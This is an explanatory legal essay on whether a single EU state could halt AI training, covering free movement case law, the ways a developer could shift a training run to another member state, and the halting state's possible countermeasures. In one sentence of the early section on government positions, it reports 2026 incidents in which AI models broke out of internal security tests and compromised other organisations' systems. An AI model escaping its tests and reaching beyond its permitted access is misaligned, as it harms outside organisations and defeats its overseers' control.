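# Can one EU member state halt AI training alone? Free movement law, public security and Article 347 TFEU

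## The single market rules that a national halt would meet

A national halt to AI training is a binding law or order that forbids companies to start or continue specified training in one country. In the European Union, it would apply within a single market, where companies, services, equipment and staff move among 27 states under rules that no state can change alone. No court has ruled on a national halt, so its legality depends on how judges would apply existing law, much of which comes from disputes over subjects such as lawyers' offices and lottery tickets.

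Suppose the Netherlands orders a developer in Amsterdam to stop a training run, the continuous computation, often weeks or months long, that produces the numerical weights of an AI model. The developer has a subsidiary in France and a contract for rented servers in Finland. It also holds a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state, from which its engineers can resume the run on other machines. The order applies only in the Netherlands, so unless something else prevents it, the developer can send the checkpoint to Finland and continue training there. In this example, the Netherlands is the halting state and Finland is the host state. Whether the order is lawful is a separate question from whether it stops the training, because even if it survives every legal challenge, the developer could still finish the same model in Finland a few weeks late.

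### How close any government has come

As of early December 2026, no member state appears to have proposed ordering a halt to AI training. Since September, European leaders have instead called for slower development and compulsory testing, preferably by international agreement. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of the most capable models, known as frontier models. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries. Members of the European Parliament gave her a mixed reception. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics among them pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. That objection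 is even stronger against a halt by a single state, which can stop only the training within its borders.

A week after the speech, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the Commission. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the statement calls for mandatory testing before release, with access for qualified outside experts, and for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls for perhaps a new international body to write the standards, check compliance and convene governments once AI systems reach a preset level of capability. None of these measures is a halt, though governments could come to agree on one through such a body. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Finland and the Netherlands. France did not sign, so a developer looking for a host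 state would find at least one large member state whose government has not signed up even to these milder demands.

Three days later, in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, Nicolaï (2026), a Dutch senator for the Party for the Animals, asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies have the power to detect, investigate, limit and if necessary immediately end a threat arising from the autonomous behaviour of a private company's AI system, and which legal provisions grant that power. He had in mind the incidents of 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal security tests and compromised other organisations' systems. He also reminded ministers that in a joint analysis from December 2024, the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had concluded that AI capable of taking control over people was "for now" no threat to national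 security. A government that wanted to defend a halt on security grounds would have to explain what had changed since then.

The Dutch government does not want a ban. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked at what point the state would stop further AI development. Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, replied for the government that the main framework is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and that there is no point at which a ban on AI development begins. Developers of the most powerful models must instead evaluate and reduce their models' systemic risks. On 26 October Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) reported that the cabinet rejected a ban on superintelligent AI but accepted that rapid development could eventually bring risks that disrupt society. The report is probably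 based on *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (2026), which Aerdts sent to parliament the same day and which covers the same subject.

Cedar News does not give the reasons, legal or political, so its report cannot settle whether EU law was one of them. In the June letter, Aerdts described what the AI Act contains and did not argue that EU law prevents the Netherlands from going further. The letter does show that the government wants the country to lead in responsible AI innovation and is investing in AI infrastructure. The cabinet's 28-page AI strategy of 6 November has similar aims. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a plan to benefit from AI, control reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security. On the June evidence, the simpler reading of the Dutch position is that the government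 does not want a ban. That leaves open what a later government with a different view of the danger would be allowed to do.

### The freedoms in play

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) guarantees the free movement of goods, persons, services and capital. Lawyers usually divide "persons" into workers and businesses, which makes five freedoms in practice, and two of these matter most for AI training.

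Freedom of establishment, under Article 49 TFEU, is the right to set up and run a business, branch or subsidiary in another member state. It protects the Amsterdam developer's French subsidiary, as well as a German company that has opened a training site in Amsterdam and now receives the Dutch order. Freedom to provide services, under Article 56, is the right to sell or buy services across a border. It covers the Finnish server contract and protects the customer as well as the seller. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Luisi and Carbone* (1984) that people may travel to another member state to receive a service. If a Spanish hospital has commissioned a model from the Amsterdam developer, the halt also interrupts a service sold from the Netherlands to Spain.

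The other three freedoms matter less. Free movement of goods covers the processors and servers. A company could still import them during a halt, but a ban on using a product can count as a barrier to trade in it. In *Mickelsson and Roos* (2009) the Court treated Swedish limits on where people could ride jet-skis as such a barrier, because few people buy a machine that they may hardly use. The argument is weaker for AI processors, because their owners could still use them to run finished models or do scientific computing. Free movement of workers lets EU citizens on the developer's staff take jobs in the host state. The halt would not stop them from doing so, and the Court has refused to find a restriction where the effect on workers is too uncertain and indirect, as in *Graf* (2000), a dispute over severance pay. Free movement of capital, under Article 63, protects investors in the Amsterdam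 data centre. Unlike the other four freedoms, it also protects investors from outside the Union.

### Why a developer could enforce them in a national court

Individuals and companies can enforce these rights as well as the Commission. Under the doctrine of direct effect, which the Court established in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), they can rely on sufficiently clear Treaty provisions before their national courts. Under the doctrine of primacy, from *Costa v ENEL* (1964), EU law prevails over conflicting national law, even a statute that parliament passed later. In *Simmenthal* (1978) the Court added that every national judge must set the conflicting rule aside without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to remove it.

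The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament comply with it, so a developer could not defeat a statutory halt by invoking constitutional rights. The developer could still ask the same judge to disapply the statute because it conflicts with Article 49 or 56. Disapplying the statute is narrower than annulling it, because the halt would remain law and the judge would decline to apply it only where it conflicts with EU law.

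### When a national rule counts as a restriction

The standard test comes from *Gebhard* (C-55/94), decided in 1995. Reinhard Gebhard, a German lawyer, had opened his own office in Milan and used the Italian title *avvocato*. The Milan bar suspended him for six months, and he argued that the Italian rules infringed his freedom of establishment. The Court held that any national measure liable to hinder the exercise of a Treaty freedom, or make it less attractive, needs a justification. The measure must meet four conditions:

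- the state applies it without discrimination;
- an imperative requirement in the general interest justifies it;
- it is suitable for securing its objective;
- it goes no further than necessary to attain that objective.

The threshold for a restriction is low, and a rule can meet it even if it treats domestic and foreign companies exactly alike and the legislature never considered trade. *Schindler* (1994) is a useful comparison because it concerned a near-total ban on an activity. The United Kingdom prohibited large lotteries, whoever ran them. Two agents working from the Netherlands for a German state lottery posted advertisements to British residents, and customs officers intercepted the advertisements. The Court found that the ban was a restriction on services even though it did not discriminate, but upheld it because of the social harms of gambling.

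*Alpine Investments* (1995) is closer to a halt in another respect, because the restriction came from the state where the company was based. The Dutch finance ministry had barred a Dutch commodity futures broker from telephoning potential clients, including those in other member states, without their prior consent. The Court again found a restriction and accepted it, this time to protect the reputation of the Dutch financial sector. A government therefore loses little by admitting that its measure is a restriction, since it must then justify the measure and the Court accepted the justification in both cases.

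A halting state could still argue that its halt is not a restriction. In *Commission v Italy* (C-565/08, 2011), on maximum fees for lawyers, the Court held that a rule is not a restriction merely because other member states have less strict rules. The Netherlands might likewise argue that its law is just stricter than Finland's, and that the Treaty does not promise uniform laws. This argument fits rules that change the terms of doing business better than it fits a prohibition. Italian and foreign lawyers could still practise in Italy under the fee limits, whereas a halt would ban the activity altogether, for the German company's Amsterdam site as much as for its Dutch rivals. On the reasoning in *Schindler*, a court would very probably find a restriction wherever the halt affects a business or customer from another member state.

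### Who can rely on the freedoms

Many of the companies that a halt would affect belong to groups based outside Europe, but the Treaty can still protect them. Article 54 TFEU gives freedom of establishment to companies formed under the law of a member state that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union, wherever their shareholders live. Article 62 extends the same rule to services.

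The origin of a company's shareholders does not affect its right to rely on freedom of establishment. The Court held this in *Felixstowe Dock* (2014), where British companies in the Hutchison Whampoa group, whose parent was in Hong Kong, had claimed a tax relief that depended on a link through a Luxembourg company. It repeated the point in *Xella* (2023), a case about a Hungarian quarry. An Irish subsidiary of an American developer, or a Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese one, can therefore rely on that freedom just as a company with only European owners can.

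A parent company based outside the Union cannot itself invoke the freedom to provide services. In *Fidium Finanz* (2006), a Swiss company that offered online loans to German customers challenged a German licensing rule. The Court held that it could not rely on that freedom, or on free movement of capital instead, since the rule mainly concerned services. A Californian company that rents Dutch servers directly, with no European subsidiary in the contract, would face the same problem. Large developers can usually avoid it by having a European subsidiary sign the lease.

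Article 54 also excludes non-profit entities, and the freedoms protect only economic activity. A university that trains a model for research on a public supercomputer, without customers or fees, may have no free movement claim of its own against a halt.

### Halts that stay within one country

The Treaty rules on establishment, services and capital concern movement between member states. They do not apply where every relevant fact lies within one state, which lawyers call a purely internal situation. The leading case is *Ullens de Schooten* (2016). A Belgian who ran a medical laboratory in Belgium had been convicted under a Belgian law on who may operate such laboratories. He sought damages from the state, arguing that the law infringed EU free movement rules. The Court held that those rules could not give him rights in a dispute with no foreign element.

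An order halting one Dutch start-up with Dutch owners, servers and customers might therefore fall outside the free movement rules entirely. The start-up could not object that the same order would have harmed foreign companies. Few developers of frontier models are in that position, because they rent computing capacity abroad and sell access to their models across Europe, and any such link can bring a case within the Treaty. Even a purely domestic case can gain a cross-border element soon after the halt begins, for example when the start-up tries to rent servers in Finland or a Belgian customer asks for the model it has ordered. The start-up could then challenge the halt only to the extent that it obstructs that cross-border activity, and would not gain a general right to train in Amsterdam.

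The form of the measure also matters. In *Ullens de Schooten* the Court listed exceptional situations in which it will interpret the freedoms even though the dispute is domestic. One arises when a national court has the power to annul a general rule that also applies to nationals of other member states. A law halting all training above a certain size would qualify if such a court were asked to annul it, even by a purely Dutch company. An individual order to a single firm would not, so a government that wanted to avoid the freedoms would do better with an order of that kind, though it would cover only one developer and the government might be asked why the others may continue. EU legislation could still bind the state, because it can apply in wholly domestic cases.

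### The order of the legal questions

A court that had to decide on a halt would work through up to five questions:

1. Does the halt restrict a Treaty freedom, and does the case involve more than one member state?
2. Has EU legislation already settled the matter? If the AI Act or another measure amounts to full harmonisation, meaning that it regulates the matter completely and leaves no room for national additions, the court tests the halt against that legislation and not against the Treaty freedoms. The Court stated this rule in *DaimlerChrysler* (2001), a case on shipments of waste.
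3. Does the state have an accepted ground? The Treaty names public policy, public security and public health. Case law adds other overriding reasons in the public interest, such as consumer protection, but in principle a state can use those only for measures that do not discriminate.
4. Is the halt proportionate, that is, suitable for its aim and no stricter than necessary?
5. If the halt fails on these points, does an exceptional clause apply, above all Article 347 TFEU, which deals with serious internal disturbances and war?

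Judges need not follow this sequence, and many would take the second question first because a clear answer to it can make the third and fourth unnecessary. The developer has the initial burden of proving that the halt hinders a cross-border activity, which in most cases will require little more than a foreign contract. The government must then justify the halt with evidence about the danger and about the effect of stopping training in one country when the developer can resume it in another.

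## How a developer can move its training to another member state

The Amsterdam developer in the earlier example already has a subsidiary in France and a contract for servers in Finland, so it could resume its training run abroad without founding a company or moving any machines. A developer without such links has more to arrange. It can move its training out of the halting state by five routes, ranging from renting servers, which sometimes takes less than a day, to converting the company into a foreign one, which takes months. All five assume that the halting state has not found a lawful way to restrict the export of data or chips.

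### Renting computing power

The developer can move fastest by renting servers in the host state. It then sends over the checkpoint, the training code and the training data the model has not yet seen. Its engineers can run the Finnish servers from Amsterdam, since they normally control large clusters over a network. If the halt also forbids people in the Netherlands to direct training elsewhere, some of the engineers will have to travel.

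Freedom to provide services protects the contract, and the customer needs no branch, licence or registration in Finland. A customer that already has a contract could resume the run the same day if the servers are idle. A new customer that wants thousands of processors would first have to agree a price, and the provider might then need weeks to free and test the machines.

Training software splits a checkpoint among the processors of a cluster, so engineers must split it again if the new cluster has a different number of processors. Common software can do this automatically. Changing from Nvidia to AMD processors is harder and could add days or weeks, because the engineers have to adapt the code and check that the model still learns as before.

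### How long the files take to transfer

A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, a number that training adjusts. Two bytes hold the working copy of the parameter, and two hold the gradient, which indicates how to change it next. The other 12 hold a more precise copy and two running averages that determine the size of each change. For a model with one trillion parameters, a checkpoint with all of this data is about 16 terabytes, or 128,000 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second transfers it in about 21 minutes. The actual file may be somewhat smaller, because engineers can leave out the gradients, which the software recalculates at every step.

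The training data usually takes longer to move. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software divides text, would take up 120 terabytes if each token were stored in four bytes. A collection of images and video could reach several petabytes (thousands of terabytes).

| What the developer sends | Size | At 100 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
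| Weights only | 2 terabytes | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Full checkpoint | 16 terabytes | 21 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Text data | 120 terabytes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
| Images and video | 5 petabytes | 4.6 days | 46 days |

These times assume the link runs at full speed throughout, and real transfers are slower. But a developer that expects a halt can copy its data abroad in advance and send a fresh checkpoint every night. It would then lose at most a day of training when the order took effect, plus the time to get the new cluster running.

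### Using a subsidiary or opening one

A company that already has a subsidiary in the host state can transfer the project to it in a few days. The parent licenses the model and the code to the subsidiary, which signs the server contract and continues the run. Freedom of establishment protects this arrangement. Using a subsidiary is slower than renting servers but more durable, because a local company can hire staff, lease a building and apply for a grid connection. It also helps a developer whose parent company is in California and cannot itself invoke the freedom to provide services.

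Opening a new subsidiary takes longer. EU company law requires member states to offer online registration and normally to complete it within ten working days for a private limited company or a branch, or within five for a company whose founders are all individuals and use a standard template. This period starts only when the founders have completed the formalities and paid the fee. The European Commission's *EU Inc* puts the delay from differing national rules at weeks or months. The developer can avoid the wait by renting the servers in its own name and transferring the contract to the subsidiary later.

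The same Commission page presents a proposal to shorten this step with an optional company form called EU Inc. It is also called the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. Founders could register such a company in under 48 hours for less than €100. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), any company could register in any member state and opt in to the new form.

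EU Inc. does not appear to have become law. The Commission proposed it on 18 March 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 23 October. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that the Council kept the two-day limit but dropped the central register that start-up founders wanted. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and the two cannot start negotiating until it does. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported on 27 October that adoption by the end of the year would be difficult. Parliament had provisionally scheduled a first reading for 12 November, but neither EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for that month's first session nor the edition for the second lists EU Inc. among the main votes. The new company form would save a developer facing a halt some days or weeks of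 paperwork, on a step the developer can postpone anyway.

### Sending staff

Some engineers may need to move, because the halt bars them from directing the run from Amsterdam or because a new cluster needs people on site. EU citizens can stay in another member state for up to three months with only a passport or identity card, and the host state may require them to register after that. They don't need a work permit. If they take jobs with the Finnish or French company, the rules on free movement of workers protect them.

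The developer can also post its staff abroad, keeping them on the Dutch payroll while they work temporarily for a client or a sister company. The developer's freedom to provide services then applies. It usually has to notify the host state's authorities by the day the work begins, and it must follow local rules on matters such as pay and working time. After 12 months, or 18 if the developer gives reasons for an extension, nearly all of the host state's labour law applies.

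Many AI researchers come from outside the Union and have no free movement rights of their own, but their employer's rights can partly make up for this. In *Vander Elst* (1994), France had fined a Belgian demolition company for sending Moroccan employees to a site in Reims without French work permits. The Court held that France could not demand work permits for people the company lawfully and regularly employed in Belgium. In *SN and Others* (2024), however, the Court allowed the Netherlands to require residence permits for Ukrainian workers whom a Slovak company had posted there for more than 90 days. A non-EU engineer could therefore reach the Finnish site quickly for a short stay, but might need a residence permit to stay for a long training run.

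### Shipping the processors

A developer that owns its processors can send them to the host state. The processors are goods under the Treaty. The European Commission's *Free Movement of Goods* (2009), a non-binding guide to the case law, defines goods as products that have a monetary value and can be the subject of commercial transactions. Article 35 TFEU prohibits a member state from restricting exports to other member states unless it can justify the restriction. The owner pays no customs duty and files no customs declaration when moving the processors within the Union.

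The guide also mentions that the Court treats electricity as goods but television signals as services. By analogy, a checkpoint sent by cable would come under services, while the same checkpoint shipped on hard drives would count as goods. The difference matters little in practice, because the halting state would have to justify blocking either.

Moving the hardware is easier than finding a building that can run it. Nvidia's current large systems hold 72 processors in a rack that weighs well over a tonne and draws roughly 130 kilowatts. A cluster of 7,200 processors fills 100 such racks, which lorries could deliver from Amsterdam to Finland in a few days. The receiving building needs liquid cooling and about 13 megawatts for the racks alone. If a suitable hall stands empty, installation and testing might take some weeks. If not, the developer has to build one. Elon Musk's xAI equipped a disused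 factory in Memphis with 100,000 processors in 122 days in 2024, but that was exceptionally fast. In much of Europe, the wait for a grid connection alone can last years. A developer that rents its Amsterdam servers also needs the owner's consent to move them.

### Converting the company

In a cross-border conversion, a company switches from one member state's law to another's but remains the same legal person, so it keeps its assets, contracts and debts. The Court developed the right to convert in three judgments.

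*Cartesio* (C-210/06, 2008) concerned a Hungarian partnership that wanted to move its head office to Italy and remain a Hungarian company. The Court held that Hungary could refuse, because each state decides what connection to its territory a company needs to exist under its law. It added that Hungary could not, without good reason, prevent a company from becoming an Italian one if Italian law accepted it. In *VALE* (C-378/10, 2012), an Italian company had left the register in Rome to continue as a Hungarian company, and the Hungarian courts refused to register the Hungarian company as its successor. The Court held that a state which lets its own companies change their legal form must not refuse the same to companies from other member states.

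The last of the three is *Polbud* (C-106/16, 2017). A Polish company transferred its registered office to Luxembourg to become a Luxembourg company, but Poland would not remove it from the Polish register until it had gone through liquidation. The Court ruled on the assumption, which Polbud disputed, that the real head office would stay in Poland. It held that freedom of establishment covers such a conversion even if the company does all its business in the state it is leaving. It found compulsory liquidation disproportionate because Poland required it without considering whether creditors were at risk or whether a bank guarantee would protect them. The Court also repeated that choosing a state for its more favourable law is not in itself an abuse. In *Cross-border mobility of companies* (2017), Bayer and Schmidt welcomed the judgment as the end of a long dispute. It came more than six years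 after Polbud's shareholders decided to move the company.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2121* (2019) replaced this litigation with a procedure for limited liability companies. Member states had until 31 January 2023 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/2121*. The main steps are:

1. The management gives shareholders and employees a report on the conversion at least six weeks before the shareholders' meeting, and publishes the draft terms at least one month before it.
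2. The shareholders approve the terms by the majority that national law requires, which must lie between two thirds and 90% of the votes represented.
3. A court, notary or other authority in the departure state checks the conversion within three months. It can take up to three more if it needs to investigate a suspected abuse, and longer in complex cases if it explains the delay.
4. An authority in the destination state checks that the company meets local requirements and registers it. The departure state then removes it from its own register.

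Six weeks' notice and a full three-month check add up to about four and a half months, or seven and a half if the authority extends the check. Preparing the documents and completing the fourth step take additional time. Where employees have a right to board seats, negotiations over those seats can add six months or more. A small subsidiary can move faster by skipping the report if all its shareholders agree and its only employees are its managers, but it must still publish the draft terms a month ahead.

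The authority in the departure state must refuse its certificate if it finds that the conversion has an abusive or fraudulent purpose aimed at evading national law. A developer that converted to escape a halt would risk refusal on this ground. In reply, it could cite *Polbud* and the directive's preamble, which treats moving the company's economic activity to the destination state as a sign that there is no abuse. The authority may also require the company to first settle or secure its obligations to public bodies, including those from ongoing proceedings, so a pending fine for breaching the halt could delay the certificate.

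A developer seldom needs to convert, because conversion changes the law that governs the company but doesn't move its computers. The halt applies to all training on Dutch territory, whoever carries it out. It would still apply to a developer that became a Luxembourg company but kept its servers in Amsterdam, but not to a Dutch company's training in Finland. Conversion could matter if the Netherlands also forbade companies under Dutch law to train abroad, or if the developer wanted to leave for good. Even then, the developer could probably continue the training run sooner by selling or licensing the project to a sister company in another state.

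### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

A developer can also move its training to Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU, because the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA) extends the free movement of goods, persons, services and capital to them. A Dutch developer can therefore rent servers in Norway, open a subsidiary there or send EU citizens to work there with largely the same protection as in Finland. In *Ospelt* (2003), a dispute over the sale of farmland in Austria, the Court of Justice said that EEA rules which match the Treaty freedoms should have the same meaning throughout the EEA.

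Norway is in the EEA but outside the EU customs union, so an owner shipping processors there must file customs declarations. Its cheap hydropower and cool climate have attracted some of Europe's largest AI projects. Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EEA, so a developer moving there could not rely on EEA free movement rules.

### Where the computing capacity is

Law and file transfers would delay a well-prepared developer by a few days at most, so the move depends mainly on whether the host state has enough spare processors. An Nvidia H100, a widely used processor from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that during training. At that rate, about 3,200 H100s would need 90 days to perform 10^25 operations, the amount above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. A run ten times as large would need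 about 32,000 H100s to finish in the same time.

Europe has a small share of the world's supply. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. That leaves a tenth for every other country. The dataset covers only a minority of all clusters, so the shares are approximate. The sites below are among the larger ones in the EU and Norway. LUMI has been running since 2022, and operators and their customers announced or opened the others in 2025 and early 2026:

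| Site | Processors, installed or planned | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 Nvidia GB300 | Microsoft |
| Jülich, Germany (JUPITER) | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | researchers and some companies |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 | Mistral |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 Nvidia GB300 | Microsoft |
| Kajaani, Finland (LUMI) | about 12,000 AMD MI250X | researchers and some companies |
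| Munich, Germany | about 10,000 Nvidia processors | industrial customers of Deutsche Telekom |

Several of these sites are large enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so about 1,300 of them could complete the run in 90 days. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known model developer, said it trained its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 13,000 GB300s for 90 days, which is nearly the whole of the French site or slightly more than the Portuguese one.

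But few of these processors are likely to be free. Microsoft reserved the capacity at Narvik and Sines before the machines were running. JUPITER and LUMI are public supercomputers whose operators allocate time by application, so a company cannot buy a few months on them at short notice. If a developer had six weeks left of a run on 8,000 processors and could find only 2,000 similar ones in Finland, the remaining work would take about 24 weeks. The halt would delay the model by more than four months but would not stop it.

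European developers have used computers in other countries for years. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang et al. (2023) thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, for resources and help with one of the first models from the French company Mistral. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained its 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen model on LUMI in Finland. For these developers, training in another member state was an ordinary way to obtain processors they could not get at home.

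Mistral is now building its own sites in two countries. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip its site in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, where it planned 44 megawatts of capacity. A month earlier it had announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, including a 23-megawatt site in Borlänge due to open in 2027. If France halted training before the Swedish site opened, Mistral would have to rent capacity from others. After that, it could move a training run to its own site in Borlänge, but with about half the power. A run that had filled the French site would take roughly twice as long and displace all other work in Borlänge.

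A developer might also free up capacity in another member state by swapping work with a company there. A halt forbids only training, so the developer's processors in Amsterdam could still run finished models for customers. A Finnish company that uses its own servers to run such models could serve its customers from Amsterdam instead, while the Dutch developer trained in Finland. Customers would notice little, since data travels between the two countries in a few hundredths of a second. The companies would need compatible machines and a reason to cooperate, but a large cloud provider with data centres in both countries could make the swap within its own network. More training could therefore move to the host state than its idle capacity suggests.

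## What the halting state can do to prevent or counter the move

A government that orders a halt will probably expect developers to try to continue elsewhere. It could forbid the Amsterdam developer to move its company, data or processors out of the country. It could also forbid Dutch companies and residents to train models abroad, or it could let the training go ahead in Finland but keep the finished model out of the Netherlands. Each would be a new restriction that needs its own justification, so a court that had accepted the halt could still refuse to apply a measure meant to make it effective.

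### Stopping the company from leaving

The judgment most favourable to the halting state is *Daily Mail* (81/87, 1988). A British holding company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands, mainly to avoid British tax on a sale of shares, while remaining a British company. British law required the Treasury's consent for this. The Court held that freedom of establishment gave the company no right to make such a move, because a company exists only through the national law that created it. But the Court also said that the freedom would be meaningless if a home state could forbid companies to leave and set up in another member state.

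*Daily Mail* would therefore help a government strip a developer of its Dutch legal status for moving its head office to Helsinki, but would not help it stop the developer from opening a Finnish subsidiary or renting Finnish servers, which is all the training requires. Later conversion cases, such as *Polbud*, also let the developer leave by converting into a Finnish company.

In *National Grid Indus* (C-371/10, 2011), the Court rejected several governments' argument that a state which may refuse to let a company move its seat may also attach any condition to the move. National Grid Indus, a Dutch company, had moved its management to the United Kingdom, as Dutch law allowed, and the Dutch tax authorities demanded immediate tax on an unrealised currency gain. The Court held that the Netherlands could calculate the tax when the company left but had to let it choose to pay later.

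The Netherlands could tax the increase in a half-trained model's value when the developer moves it to another member state. EU law already requires such a tax when a company moves assets to a branch in another member state, and lets the company spread the payment over five years. The tax would make leaving more expensive, but the developer could finish its training run long before it had paid most of it.

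A company usually keeps the protection of the Treaty whatever its motive for leaving. In *Viking* (C-438/05, 2007), a Finnish ferry operator wanted to put its ship *Rosella* under the Estonian flag to replace the Finnish crew with a cheaper Estonian one. A Finnish union threatened to strike, and an international union federation told its members not to negotiate with the company. The Court held that this collective action restricted freedom of establishment, even though the unions were private bodies exercising a fundamental right. They could justify it only if jobs or working conditions were seriously threatened and the action was suitable and necessary. A government that blocked a developer's departure would face at least as strict a test.

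The government might prefer to require its consent before a developer closes or moves a training site. The nearest precedent is *AGET Iraklis* (C-201/15, 2016), about a Greek cement maker 89% owned by the French group Lafarge. Greek law let the authorities refuse collective redundancies. According to Reuters' *Greek law limiting mass layoffs overturned by EU court*, the Greek government had blocked the company's plans in 2013 because of the economic crisis and high unemployment.

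The Court of Justice of the European Union held that freedom of establishment includes the freedom to scale down or give up a business. A state may still require companies to notify planned redundancies and may oppose some of them to protect workers. But the Greek law before the Court failed because one of its criteria for opposing redundancies, the interests of the national economy, was purely economic. The other two, the situation of the company and conditions in the labour market, were too vague for employers to know when the authorities would refuse.

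To avoid both faults, a Dutch consent scheme could not aim to keep AI jobs or investment in the Netherlands, and it would need precise criteria, such as the size of the training run and the results of specified safety tests. The Court accepted the Greek scheme in principle partly because it regulated redundancies without ruling them out, so a scheme under which ministers always refused consent would be harder to defend.

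A travel ban on every engineer who knows how to train a large model would almost certainly be unlawful. Under the EU's free movement directive, a state may restrict an EU citizen's right to leave on security grounds only because of that person's own conduct.

### Keeping the data in the country

The developer most needs to take its checkpoint. An order to keep the checkpoint in the Netherlands would be a data localisation requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1807* (2018) prohibits such requirements for non-personal data unless they are justified by public security and proportionate. The definition covers any national rule that requires processing in a particular member state or "hinders the processing of data in any other Member State". Processing includes storing, altering, using and transmitting data, so it covers both the transfer of the checkpoint and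 the training that follows.

The halt is not a localisation requirement, because it stops processing in the Netherlands but leaves the developer free to do it elsewhere. The government could therefore defend it with any overriding reason that the case law accepts. If the government also banned data exports, that ban would be harder to defend, because only public security could justify it.

The regulation leaves the state some room. It does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble states that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The state must send the Commission drafts of general rules but not of decisions addressed to one company, so an order to a single developer could take effect sooner. A state may also require a user to bring data back temporarily if the user is abusing its rights and the authorities urgently need access. The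 state must inform the Commission if the data has to stay for more than 180 days. A regulator might use this power to inspect a checkpoint that a developer had put out of its reach, but the power exists to secure access to data, so it would be a poor basis for stopping the training.

A government might also argue that the checkpoint contains personal data and so falls outside the 2018 regulation. European data protection authorities accept that some models do contain personal data, because users can extract information about real people from them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids states to restrict the movement of personal data within the Union for reasons of data protection, but the state would be halting training for other reasons. If the argument succeeded, a court would test the ban against the Treaty freedoms, which allow more justifications.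 However, the 2018 regulation still applies to the non-personal part of a mixed dataset. Where the two parts are inextricably linked, as they probably are in a model's weights, the regulation provides only that the GDPR continues to apply, so the outcome is uncertain.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the 2018 regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital legislation. The proposal, available from the Council of the EU, would move the ban on localisation to a new Article 32h of the Data Act, with the same exception for public security. *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, treats the repeals as consolidation but warns that the proposal carries over some provisions only in part. The proposed chapter on the free flow of data contains only the ban and the duty to notify, so the temporary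 power to bring data back may disappear.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Until the two agree, a court would apply the 2018 regulation.

### Stopping the processors from leaving

The European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36 of the Treaty* (2021) explains that the Court reads Article 35 TFEU, which bans restrictions on exports to other member states, more narrowly than the matching ban on import restrictions. The leading case is *Groenveld* (1979), in which a Dutch company challenged a rule that barred sausage makers from processing horsemeat. The rule applied equally to sausages for Dutch and foreign customers, and the Court held that it was not an export restriction. A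 halt resembles that rule because it forbids an activity regardless of where the product will go.

A ban on shipping processors to Finland is different because it targets exports directly. Less direct measures can also fall under Article 35 if they affect exports more than domestic sales. In *Hidroelectrica* (2020) the Court applied Article 35 to Romanian measures that gave priority to supplying electricity on the national market. A Dutch rule that required owners to offer their processors to domestic buyers first would face the same objection.

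The government could try to justify an export ban on public security grounds, as Hungary did for its controls on exports of building materials in *Commission v Hungary* (C-499/23). The government would have to explain why processors that may lawfully run finished models in Amsterdam become a danger when their owner moves them to Finland. It could answer that the owner will use them for training there, but Finland allows training and can regulate it.

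Export control law is relevant because the same processors can serve civilian and military purposes, but it restricts transfers within the Union less than exports from it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, requires a licence to export listed items from the Union. For transfers within the Union, the text published by EU Monitor requires one only for the most sensitive items, set out in a shorter list, Annex IV. The rule covers software and technology as well as equipment, and the Austrian economy ministry's guidance, BMWET's *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items*, confirms that sending software or technology electronically counts as a transfer.

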